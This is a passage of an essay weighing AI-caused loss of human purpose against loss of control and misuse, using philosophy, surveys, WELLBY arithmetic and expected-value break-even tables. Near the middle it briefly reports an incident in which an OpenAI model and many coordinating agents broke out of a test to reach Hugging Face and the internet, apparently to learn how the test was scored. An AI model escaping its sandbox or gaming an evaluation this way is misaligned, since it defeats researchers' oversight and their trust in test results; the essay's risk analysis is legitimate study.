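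The study would need about 6,500 office workers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is less than half the effect of work on depression in the refugee camp. With the usual 5% significance level, each of the two groups needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1², or roughly 1,570 people. Colleagues in the same office tend to resemble each other, which might raise this to about 2,170, and if a third of the participants drop out, each group has to start with about 3,250. A small number of severe losses might barely change the average, so the researchers should also report the share of people whose scores fell a long way and stayed low. A sample of this size could detect a rise in that share from 5% to about 7.5%.

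Keeping the waiting offices from using AI would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway, and in the next about a quarter did, despite clearer warnings. Over two years, most people in the waiting offices would probably use a chatbot on their phones. The researchers would have to record how much AI everyone used but still compare the offices as originally assigned, which would understate any effect. They should also publish their analysis plan in advance and let outsiders inspect the data.

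## Whether the loss would last and what could prevent it

A five-year study could show that AI had taken away people's purpose, but not that they would never get it back. How bad the loss is depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose that in 2040 machines take over nearly all useful work, and every adult permanently loses their main purpose. If their children grow up with purposes of their own, the loss shrinks as the older people die, and by about 2120 almost nobody suffers from it. That would be terrible for billions of people, and perhaps a catastrophe, but not an existential one. If the children and grandchildren found nothing worth doing either, the number of people harmed would keep growing for as long as humanity survived.

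### The case for recovery

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei is hopeful that people would still find meaning. He argues that a task probably doesn't become meaningless just because an AI system could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. He might spend a day trying to get faster at biking up a mountain, and he doesn't mind that someone else is much faster. He also thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. People who want a sense of accomplishment could spend years on a very difficult project, as people now do when they try to found companies or become Hollywood actors.

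These examples show that people don't need to be the best, but they don't show that people can do without being useful. The slow cyclist may still be useful as a dentist. Amodei grants that people can contribute today even if others are better than they are, and that they may find meaning in the economic value they produce. In his 2026 essay, he therefore says that society has to break the link between producing economic value and feeling that one's life has worth. He calls this a matter of attitude, but it is hard for one person to stop tying his worth to his job when everyone around him still ties worth to work.

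Amodei also compares people today to hunter-gatherers, who might have imagined that life would be meaningless without hunting and its rituals, and that a well-fed technological society would have no purpose. If they would have been wrong about us, we have good reason to distrust our own guesses about what later generations will live for. But the hunters' descendants became farmers, mill workers and nurses, and other people still needed their work. The comparison also leaves out hunters who lived through the change, as the Crow did when the buffalo disappeared. Amodei admits that he has no clear answers, and he runs an AI company, which gives him an interest in the hopeful view.

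The writer David Chapman is more confident, and doubts that much meaning would disappear at all. His essay *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (2026) considers what people might live for if AI goes surprisingly well. Things stop mattering to people all the time, such as an old love affair or a public row from a few years ago, and new things come to matter instead. He thinks only a minority find their work meaningful, and that many others enjoy the company but not the work. He imagines that they could keep the company without the tedium in a greatly improved version of village life.

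Chapman also considers the fear that if AI satisfied every desire, people would have nothing to look forward to and would become listless consumers, like the humans in the film *WALL-E*. He answers that hope was always a way of avoiding the present, which is the only place anyone finds meaning, and that the present would still be there. This may help someone who is always waiting for life to begin. But purpose in the strict sense requires aims for the future, so a person could enjoy every day in Chapman's village and still have no purpose.

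### People who live through the change

Old sources of meaning usually fade one at a time, but Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, considers what happens when a large part of someone's life goes at once. He argues that not everyone who loses a job can turn to family, sport, religion or hobbies for meaning, though he accepts that these can provide it and that some may be better than a job. He calls this the accessibility problem. On the theories he favours, meaning comes from projects and identities that a person has built up over many years. A designer who loses her work may have neither the training nor the wish to find consolation in music, and the habits that made design so absorbing may even get in her way.

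He distinguishes a "meaning whack", the sudden loss of a source of meaning in a life, from a "meaning wipe", the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role. A lorry driver whose firm goes bankrupt suffers a whack but can apply to another firm. When a trade dwindles over fifty years, that is a wipe, but its last members can work until they retire. If self-driving lorries replaced drivers within a few years, both would happen at once. Drivers who saw life on the road as part of their identity would have little time to adapt and no similar role to move into.

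Other people's opinions would make this worse. As long as most people still have jobs and admire success at work, those who lose their jobs may come to see themselves as losers in general. Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who attribute the rise in "deaths of despair" among working-class Americans more to the loss of meaning, dignity and community than to the loss of money. Scripter suspects that a basic income may be necessary, but he doesn't expect it to make up for the other losses.

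This is a good argument that people who live through the change could suffer a serious loss, and that some of them might never recover, but it doesn't show that humanity's loss would be permanent. Scripter limits it to the years between mass unemployment and a settled society without work, and notes that later generations may have nothing to mourn. His theory also gives a reason to expect recovery. If people's identities grow out of what they do and the society they live in, children who grow up among choirs and football clubs can build their identities around those. It's unclear whether those identities would be as good as the ones people lost.

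Scripter's argument would apply more widely if the transition never ended. Suppose a translator loses her work at 30, retrains as a tour guide, loses that job at 38, and takes up a multiplayer game that everyone else has abandoned for something newer by the time she is 45. If this kept happening to each generation, nobody would have time for the long projects that he thinks give life meaning. But AI would have to disrupt friendship, religion and sport as quickly as jobs, and people still play chess decades after machines became better at it.

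How people leave work also affects how much they lose. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of evidence relevant to different AI futures, reports that involuntary job loss significantly harms people's life satisfaction and their mental and physical health, though their everyday mood often stays stable. Retirement seems to do less harm, despite a risk of cognitive decline and perhaps a small loss of purpose. A change slow enough to let drivers retire when they chose would probably spare many of them the harm of losing their jobs, and Scripter is sympathetic to slowing AI down.

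### How the loss could become permanent

The loss would be permanent only if something stopped later generations from recovering. One possible obstacle is that older people would no longer pass on what they know. A manual on dry-stone walling is a poor substitute for a summer working beside someone skilled. AI makes lost skills easier to recover than they used to be, since it could record experts in great detail and teach anyone who asked. Values are harder to preserve than techniques. A boy who knew nobody who had ever kept at anything difficult could watch thousands of hours of violin lessons and still not see why anyone would practise scales for years. But people have revived things that seemed lost. In the late nineteenth century, enthusiasts began to make Hebrew an everyday language again after it had been nobody's mother tongue for well over a thousand years. They could do this partly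 because others had kept using it in prayer and scholarship.

People who tried to keep their old ways could lose out to competitors. In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company refused to build something, others soon would, and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. In September he shifted somewhat in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. Users of AI face similar pressure. An architect who insists on drawing everything by hand may lose her clients to a firm that doesn't.

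Competitive pressure falls mainly on businesses and governments. An amateur choir, for example, can survive without singing better than its rivals. Competition could therefore make the loss of useful work permanent without affecting play, friendship or worship, unless entertainment companies also took up the free time people need for them.

Dependence on machines would make it hard to go back. If a region switched off the machines on its farms to give people useful work, it might have poor harvests for years, and few parents would let their children go hungry for a sense of purpose. People might also lose the power to make their rulers give useful work back. Bryson (2025), in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, worries that disconnecting people from the recognised economy makes them expendable, at least in the eyes of tyrants. This loss of power is the strongest reason to expect a permanent loss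 of useful work, but it requires most of the case for gradual disempowerment to be right. Even then, the loss of purpose would be permanent only if people couldn't find purpose in anything they could do without their rulers' permission.

The loss could also last without anyone preventing recovery, because people might stop noticing it. Someone who has never had a demanding aim may not miss having one, so she would have no reason to look for one even if the boatyards and music schools were still open.

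### If people are content

Suppose a woman born in 2070 spends her days talking to AI companions, watching stories they make for her, and walking by the sea. She has no aims beyond the end of the week, and she says truthfully that she is happy. It isn't obvious that anyone else is in a position to say she has lost something.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe the experiences were real. Nozick thought people had good reasons not to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

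People may refuse the machine partly because they don't want to give up the life they know. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along. Only about half wanted to leave it for a real life unlike the one they were used to.

Even if Nozick was right, Mira isn't in his machine. The sea is real, and she knows her companions are software. His argument applies more directly to someone who wrongly believes she is contributing to society. It is a reason not to judge Mira's life by her happiness alone, but it doesn't show that her life is bad.

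Mira's contentment is also weak evidence that she has all she needs if she is content only because nobody ever showed her anything else. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when people have learned to want only what they can get, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have used the idea to explain why very deprived people sometimes report being satisfied, and why governments shouldn't conclude that such people need nothing.

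The same doubt applies to people who fear a life without work. The philosopher Michael Cholbi, whom Scripter cites, regards the desire for work as an adaptive preference, meaning that people who have to work for a living may learn to want it. A man in 2026 who can't imagine a good life without a job could be in much the same position as Mira, who can't imagine one with a job. Even if both have adapted to their circumstances, we can't tell from that which of them is mistaken.

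A more useful test is whether their preferences would survive a fair trial of the alternative. Mira could spend a year learning to build boats with people who love doing it. If she then went back to her stories and her walks, it would be hard to insist that she was missing something. If she stayed at the boatyard, she would have learned that she had been. The test has limits, because the year would change what she wants, and some activities take much longer than a year to enjoy. But it points to facts that outsiders can check, such as whether there is still a boatyard, whether anyone would teach her, and whether her companions would talk her out of going. Closing off nearly all such options would be a fault in a society, whatever its inhabitants thought of it, and a reason to call it a desired dystopia.

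Mira might reply that this is paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good without their consent. She never asked for boat-building lessons, and intellectuals have long deplored how other people spend their free time. Her objection is strong against forcing her into the boatyard but much weaker against keeping the boatyard open, though taxpayers might have to pay for it. It is weaker still for children, because nobody can bring up a child without influencing what she will want, and most countries already make children learn to read before they are old enough to agree. Schools could also make every child practise something difficult for a few years, then let them drop it.

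### Purpose in virtual worlds

Ziesche and Yampolskiy want to replace lost purposes more directly. Besides a basic income, people would have "unconditional basic meaning", which AI could provide through virtual worlds designed around each user's ikigai. In such worlds, people need never run out of things to do. The paper on these worlds begins with a quotation from *Permutation City* about a character who has written over 300 comic operas and spent 67 years studying the human brain.

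Whether they would gain a purpose worth having depends partly on whether a virtual life can be meaningful. In a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Meaning in Life*, Danaher gives four arguments that it can, and is cautiously optimistic. Rodley (2025), in *The Virtual Society*, argues that fully immersive virtual societies could be good for people who know their surroundings are simulated, since they would not be deceived as people in Nozick's machine are. This view has some merit, because a game of chess on a screen is as real as one on a wooden board.

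Tailoring each virtual world to one person is a bigger problem. Real singers in a virtual choir rely on each other, but if all the singers except one are software, nobody needs that person to turn up. She may feel that she is contributing even though no one else is there to benefit. Shared worlds would avoid this, though they would suit each person less well.

It is also unclear how a government could provide meaning unconditionally. It can pay everyone the same income whatever they do, but an achievement requires effort and the possibility of failure. At most, a government could guarantee everyone access to worthwhile challenges, and some people would turn them down.

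Someone would also have to run the virtual worlds. Turner, a philosopher of technology, discusses Andrew McStay's argument that the metaverse, a planned network of shared virtual spaces, serves the interests of rich technology companies rather than the public good. If a billion people depended on one company for their sense of purpose, it could charge them whatever it liked or change that purpose to suit its advertisers. To be safe, people would need to be able to leave and take their friends and whatever they had built with them.

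### Guaranteed work and activities reserved for people

The job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl improved people's lives, but the municipality had work that it wanted done. Bryson also prefers better employment to a basic income. She would raise minimum wages and enforce good working conditions so that more people could afford to hire each other. She thinks we are more secure when someone depends on us. Both approaches require work that people still want other people to do.

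A government can no longer count on automation to take dull work and leave more rewarding jobs alone. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares how satisfying and meaningful people found 417 occupations with two estimates of how easily machines could do them. With estimates from 2013, the most automatable jobs tended to be the less satisfying and meaningful ones. With estimates from 2023, which take large language models into account, this pattern disappeared. AI could now do some of the tasks of teachers, therapists and senior executives, though this doesn't mean that it will replace them or that meaningful jobs are in more danger than dull ones.

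If machines could do everything, a guaranteed job would be work that nobody needed. It might still help people, because it could provide a routine and some company. In the refugee camp, work made people feel better, and the researchers found little sign that the benefit came from serving the community. But an unneeded job is less likely to provide respect. The refugees' families had no reason to think the work was pointless, while a street sweeper's neighbours would know that a machine could do his job and that the council had given it to him to keep him occupied.

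A community could also keep machines out of certain activities. Grey and Segerie mention artificial constraints that would keep people relevant, but question whether purpose preserved this way would be authentic enough to satisfy anyone. Chess suggests it can be, as long as everyone involved wants to see what people can do. Hardly anybody thinks a chess tournament is fake because computers are banned, and Bostrom's golfer imposes a similar ban on herself.

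A ban is harder to defend when somebody needs the result. If the law reserved cancer diagnosis for human doctors and machines were better at it, patients would die so that doctors could have a purpose, and the doctors would know it. Juries are a more difficult case, because the defendant needs the right verdict but many people also think that only fellow citizens should have the power to send someone to prison. Reserving work for humans is most promising for activities like this, in which people want both a good result and a human being who is responsible. Governing is another such activity, and reserving it for humans would protect people's agency even if it gave few of them a purpose.

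### Assistants that return decisions

Developers could also build assistants that hand decisions back to users. When a mother asks how to answer her son's angry message, such an assistant might ask what she wants him to understand and suggest that she write the first draft. The experiment by Shen and Tamkin weakly supports this idea, because the few programmers who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as those who worked without it.

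But users would have to want such an assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, people rated potentially disempowering conversations above average. A company whose assistant kept asking questions might therefore lose customers to one whose assistant simply wrote the message. Amodei thinks AI models should serve their users' long-term interests in a way that thoughtful people would endorse, and that improving the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour would help. A rule that applied to every company would reduce each one's risk of losing customers this way.

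Assistants that refused to make decisions would be paternalistic and annoying. It would be better to let users say in advance which decisions they want to keep. The mother might ask for help with thinking about anything that concerns her son, but not with the wording, and leave the car insurance entirely to the software. She would also need to be able to change her mind, although an assistant that gave in as soon as she was tired wouldn't protect her much.

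This would help people keep their agency, but most would have to find a purpose elsewhere. Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, thinks AI could either undermine people's ikigai (their reason for living) or help them find it. For example, an AI assistant might tell the retired teacher that a nearby school wants someone to talk to its pupils about the town's history. That would give her a reason to go back to the archive, if the school wanted a person to give the talk.

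## Comparing the risk with loss of control and misuse

If a developer assigns engineers to make its assistant hand decisions back to users, those engineers have less time to work on keeping models under control or stopping people from building weapons with them. Governments face the same tradeoff with their money and attention. Deciding how to divide these resources requires comparing all three risks by how likely they are, how much harm they would do, and how much difference early action would make. Showing that a loss of purpose would be bad isn't enough, because the other two risks are bad as well.

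### The three risks side by side

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 AI experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. The experts rated the risks they knew about, read each other's reasons and could then change their answers. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 at 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for misaligned AI if companies and governments carried on as they were. With practical, affordable precautions, their estimates fell to 12% and 9%.

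The threshold for a catastrophe in this survey was only a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%.

Loss of purpose wasn't one of the 24 risks the experts rated. The closest were loss of human agency and overreliance on AI. Overreliance came eighth when the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, but only twentieth for severity. They gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with precautions, so we wouldn't have learned much from a similar figure for loss of purpose.

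The percentages in this table are the experts' averages, and the other entries are rough judgements.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | Loss of purpose and identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | About 17% for a catastrophe from misalignment by 2030; 9% with precautions | 21% for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030; 12% with precautions | No comparable estimate. Some loss is likely if AI takes over most work; a severe, worldwide and permanent one is much less likely |
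| Severity | Up to extinction or permanent disempowerment | From costly cyberattacks to a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions, and possibly everyone | Nobody has to die. The loss could be endurable for some people and crushing for others |
| Speed | Days to years, or decades if people hand over control gradually | Hours for a cyberattack, months for a pandemic | Years to decades |
| Reversibility | None after extinction; perhaps some after a partial loss of control | Survivors can usually rebuild | Later generations could probably recover if they kept control of their institutions |
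| Quality of evidence | Real incidents and tests support the early steps, but not the last ones | A long record of attacks without AI, and tests of what AI adds | Good evidence that losing work can hurt people, but very little on whether AI reduces purpose |
| Room for action | Research, testing and limits on AI systems, mostly before anything goes wrong | The same, plus vaccines, policing and computer security | Social policy, education and product design, which people can try out and correct |

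The evidence on loss of control has become more concrete. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), an OpenAI model broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026 without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes hundreds of AI agents coordinating to reach the open internet. METR investigated and concluded in August that the attack seemed to be mainly a way to find out how the test was scored.

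This is good evidence for the first steps towards loss of control, because AI systems acted together outside their limits and the people in charge noticed late. It is much weaker evidence for the last steps, because OpenAI could still contain the agents. It is also somewhat relevant to misuse, since a criminal could presumably order the kind of attack that these agents carried out unasked.

Researchers have spent ninety years studying people who lost their work, but there is no equivalent research on people losing control of the world to AI. We therefore know more about what a loss of purpose would be like than about whether AI will cause one.

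### Counting the harm in WELLBYs

One way to compare deaths with unhappiness is to count WELLBYs. A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. If moving house raises your satisfaction from 6 to 7 for three years, you gain three WELLBYs. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose someone uses AI to engineer a virus that kills 100 million people. Each would otherwise have lived another 40 years at 5 points above neutral, the level at which being alive is neither good nor bad. The loss is 100 million × 40 × 5, or 20 billion WELLBYs.

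Now suppose that nobody dies, but that losing their purpose makes 4 billion adults half a point less satisfied with life for ten years. The total loss is 4 billion × 0.5 × 10, which is also 20 billion. By this measure, a change that many people would hardly notice is as bad as one of the deadliest pandemics in history. Some readers will conclude that a loss of purpose is more serious than they thought, and others that it is wrong to add up small harms in this way.

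If an AI system killed all 8 billion people, the loss under the same assumptions would be 1,600 billion WELLBYs. The half-point fall would have to last 800 years to match that loss. The 1,600 billion figure excludes people who would have been born later.

The results depend heavily on how long the loss lasts. If people got used to life without work after a year, they would lose 2 billion WELLBYs, a tenth of the loss from the pandemic. If it took them 40 years, the loss would be four times that of the pandemic.

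The comparison also depends on the neutral level, above which a life is worth living. A person at 7 on the scale is 5 points above neutral if neutral is 2, but only 2 points above it if neutral is 5. Setting neutral at 5 reduces the harm from the pandemic to 8 billion, while the harm from the half-point fall stays at 20 billion because nobody dies. A loss of purpose is therefore as bad as the pandemic if neutral is 2 and two and a half times as bad if neutral is 5, and people have never agreed on where neutral is.

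An average can also hide how the harm is spread. The loss would still be 20 billion WELLBYs if 400 million people fell by 5 points each and everyone else stayed the same. Most people would find that much worse than 4 billion people each falling by half a point, because it would ruin 400 million lives.

These sums leave out probability. A 1% chance of extinction has an expected loss of 16 billion WELLBYs, a little less than the loss from a half-point fall that is certain to happen. If the chance of extinction is above 1.25%, extinction is the bigger concern on these numbers, even if the fall is certain.

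Nobody knows whether a half-point fall in life satisfaction is realistic. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review, describes research on AI's effect on life satisfaction as scarce and mostly conceptual. In the refugee camp, cash raised life satisfaction as much as work did. If that were true everywhere and AI made everyone richer, the fall might be close to zero, even though people had lost something to do.

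The measure also misses much of what this debate is about. Mira, who lives happily among her AI companions without any aims, might rate her life at 8 out of 10, so WELLBYs would show no loss from her lack of purpose. Conversely, someone who takes on the care of a sick parent can gain a strong purpose but become less satisfied because she is always tired.

Measuring purpose separately and adding it to the total would count part of the harm twice, because many people become less satisfied when they lose their purpose. It would also require deciding how many points of satisfaction a point of purpose is worth, and Lederman and the pessimists he argues with disagree about that.

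### How much of the future is at stake

People who care about the very long term want to know how much of the value of humanity's future each risk would destroy. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) calculates the expected value of the future by multiplying two factors, surviving and flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, that would leave the future with roughly no value. Flourishing is how good the future would be if humanity avoided such a catastrophe, as a share of the best feasible future.

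MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of surviving and a future that is 10% as good as it could be, which gives an expected value of 8%. Removing every threat to survival would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points.

The 72-point gap covers everything that could be wrong with a future in which humanity survives, not only a loss of purpose. The problems MacAskill suggests working on include concentration of power, the values of AI systems, and the rights of digital beings. A loss of purpose could account for some of the gap, but his numbers don't show how much.

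To see what it would take for a loss of purpose to be as bad as extinction, suppose extinction has a 5% chance. If humanity survives, there is a 30% chance that it permanently loses its purpose, which destroys a fraction *L* of the future's value. Let a future with neither disaster be worth 1. The simplest comparison is:

- Expected loss from extinction: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
- Expected loss from lack of purpose: 0.95 × 0.3 × *L* = 0.285 × *L*

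These are equal when *L* is about 17.5%. But this comparison slightly overstates the loss from extinction, because some of the futures that extinction would prevent would have lost part of their value anyway. MacAskill's method compares what we would gain by removing each risk while the other remained. Removing the risk of extinction would gain 0.05 × (1 − 0.3 × *L*), which makes the two gains equal when *L* is about 16.7%. Either way, a permanent loss of purpose would have to destroy about a sixth of the future's value for the two risks to be equally bad.

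With MacAskill's method, the break-even point is simply the chance of extinction divided by the chance of losing purpose if humanity survives:

| Chance of extinction | Chance of permanent loss of purpose, given survival | Share of value the loss must destroy to be as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 16.7% |
| 1% | 30% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 3% | Impossible, since it would be more than 100% |

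The weakest estimate here is the 30% chance of a loss that later generations could never reverse, which would probably also require people to lose control of their institutions. If the chance is only 3%, the risk from a loss of purpose couldn't be as serious as the risk of extinction, even if the loss destroyed everything of value.

The share of value that would be lost depends on one's moral theory, so better surveys wouldn't settle it. It could be zero for a utilitarian if people were content, and half or more for someone who thinks most of the value of a life comes from striving and achieving.

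The two risks are also unlikely to be independent. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to MacAskill's essay, gives the example of a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% chance of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best one, while the badly run world has a 38% chance of catastrophe and a future worth 1%. Someone who prevents a catastrophe is almost certainly in the badly run world, so the future they save is worth about 1.9% on average, instead of the 10% average across both worlds. Similarly, a humanity that only just avoids extinction by AI may be especially likely to lose its purpose afterwards, which would make saving it less valuable than my table of break-even points suggests.

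MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against working on flourishing is that it may be hard to make a difference. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or fund research on misalignment, while many improvements to the long-term future need new laws or international agreements. Purpose is a partial exception because a town can open a boatyard on its own, but it is much less clear that a boatyard opened in 2027 would affect how people live in 500 years.

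### What experts and the public fear

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Fewer researchers chose extreme concern for the scenario in which near-full automation makes people struggle to find meaning in their lives than for any other. Still, over 30% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses.

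This doesn't show that the researchers thought a loss of meaning would do the least harm. As Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario can be concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. False information, such as fake videos, came first on the list, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh. Few people think fake videos are worse than such a catastrophe, but fake videos are more likely.

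Some of the researchers may have worried little about meaning because they didn't expect near-full automation within thirty years. In the same survey, the median date for the automation of all labour was 2116. But a scenario in which near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless ranked two places higher than the one about meaning. Doubts about automation can't explain that difference, so the researchers may have been somewhat more worried about losing power than about losing meaning.

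AI Impacts published the next edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, up from 5% a year earlier. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies.

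In *Being Human in 2035*, Elon University's 2025 survey of about 300 technology experts, more respondents expected AI to harm people's sense of identity and purpose by 2035 than to improve it. They weren't a random sample, and they could expect some harm without expecting a catastrophe.

Other experts' views differ. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found that an existential threat wasn't their main worry. Most of the national security experts surveyed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*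 that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

The public is worried too. In a September 2026 poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults a year earlier, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% thought it likely that AI would escape human control. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

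In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of people who work with AI and 10% of the public had a favourable view of its long-term impact. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 56% of experts and 17% of the public were optimistic, but the surveys reached different people, so the lower figures in 2026 may not mean that anyone became more pessimistic. A general fear of AI is also poor evidence about loss of purpose, because someone who expects AI to destroy humanity may never have thought about what people would live for if it didn't.

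### Whether the probabilities are reliable

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They consider three ways to estimate a probability. One is to count past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. Another is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory of AI. That leaves people's judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at predicting an event that happens once or never.

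Estimates of the risk from loss of control vary widely. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues describe, the median forecaster with a strong record gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. AI Impacts' 2023 survey found a median of 5% for a broader question that included permanent disempowerment and had no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% among the audience at a Harvard event, who answered an adapted version of that question. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than average, but a tenfold difference on nearly the same question still suggests that the estimates are unreliable.

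Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, as well as speculative calculations of tipping points. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes a critic who objects that uncertain prophecies and disputed moral judgements don't become scientific facts when someone puts them into an equation. This objection applies to the two calculations above. They can show which assumptions matter most, but not that those assumptions are true.

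The objection weakens the estimates for some of the three risks more than others. It weakens estimates for the milder forms of misuse least, because records of cyberattacks, terrorist plots and epidemics give forecasters a starting point, though they don't show how much AI will add to the risk. It weakens estimates of an AI takeover much more, because forecasters have only small incidents and incomplete theories to draw on. A permanent, worldwide loss of purpose has no precedent either, and the 30% in the worked example has even less support than the 5%.

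People might also disagree about whether a loss of purpose had happened. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to analyse the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. Disagreements about extinction and jobs came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes. Values and definitions played a larger part in disagreements about AI and human relationships. For example, one guest didn't dispute that AI companions had made people less lonely, but questioned whether companionship with a machine was the good that people wanted. Arguments about purpose often depend on values and definitions too, so two people could agree on everything Mira does and feels and still disagree about whether she has lost anything.

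Even if estimates of a risk are unreliable, the risk may not be low. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates. This approach suits the risk of losing purpose quite well, because a government can find out whether people who lost their jobs last year have found anything to do without knowing the chance of a worldwide loss of purpose in 2080.

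### How the risks interact

A loss of purpose could make loss of control more likely. People who see little point in what they do may stop checking what AI systems do, much as the Polish doctors may have become less watchful. People who have never run anything themselves would also find it harder to take over when a system failed.

Loss of control and misuse could also cause a loss of purpose. A dictator who used AI to seize power might forbid the clubs, churches and newspapers that gave people something to do. After an engineered pandemic, survivors might stay at home for years and rely on machines even more.

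Measures against one risk can make another worse. A government that watched everyone's conversations with AI might catch someone planning an attack, but people would lose some of their freedom to think and act for themselves. AI systems that supervise others might reduce the danger of a takeover but leave human safety researchers with less to do. Slowing AI development would be more likely to help with all three risks, since it would give developers more time to test their systems and workers more time to adapt.

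These connections make it easy to count the same harm twice. Saeri and colleagues warn that their categories overlap, so an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Catastrophes from different risks are also likely to happen together, so their probabilities shouldn't simply be added. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would add up to at least 180%.

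Double counting can substantially change the result of the long-term example. In 1,000 hypothetical futures, humanity dies out in 50 and survives in 950, and it permanently loses its purpose in 285 of the 950, or 30%. If 100 of those 285 losses happened because AI systems had permanently taken over every important decision, they may be counted twice, because MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive. If those 100 futures are worth almost nothing, they belong with the 50 extinctions, which makes 150 failures and leaves 850 futures in which humanity survives. Humanity loses its purpose in 185 of these, or about 22%.

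The loss of purpose now has to destroy about 69% of the future's value, up from about 17%, to be as bad as the failures to survive. The only change is where we counted 100 of the futures. Counting them in both places would make a loss of purpose look far more serious than it is.

The same can happen on a smaller scale. If a factory worker loses her job to AI, one report might count her misery as a harm of unemployment and another as a loss of purpose. A single incident can also be counted twice as evidence. The Hugging Face incident, for example, is relevant to both loss of control and misuse.

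### Deciding how to treat the risk

To avoid double counting, it helps to imagine a society where AI does most of the work, everyone has a good income, and people still control their governments and machines. The harm that people would suffer there from having nothing worthwhile to do is the part that belongs to purpose alone. Poverty and disempowerment cause the rest, and it belongs with those problems. There are then three ways to treat a loss of purpose:

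- **Rank it separately** if there is good evidence that the remaining harm would be severe for at least a tenth of the world's people, and that it would become much harder to reverse if governments waited. It would then deserve its own place beside loss of control and misuse, with its own researchers and budget.
- **Watch it as an amplifier** if the remaining harm is smaller or very uncertain, but a loss of purpose would make people noticeably worse at preventing the other two. It would then be one of the things that raise the probability of those risks, and assessors wouldn't add its harm to the total again.
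- **Leave it to ordinary social policy** if it mainly affects particular groups, such as lorry drivers or mathematicians, who could recover with help, and if it has little effect on the other risks. Pensions, retraining and community centres would then do more good than a place on a list of catastrophes.

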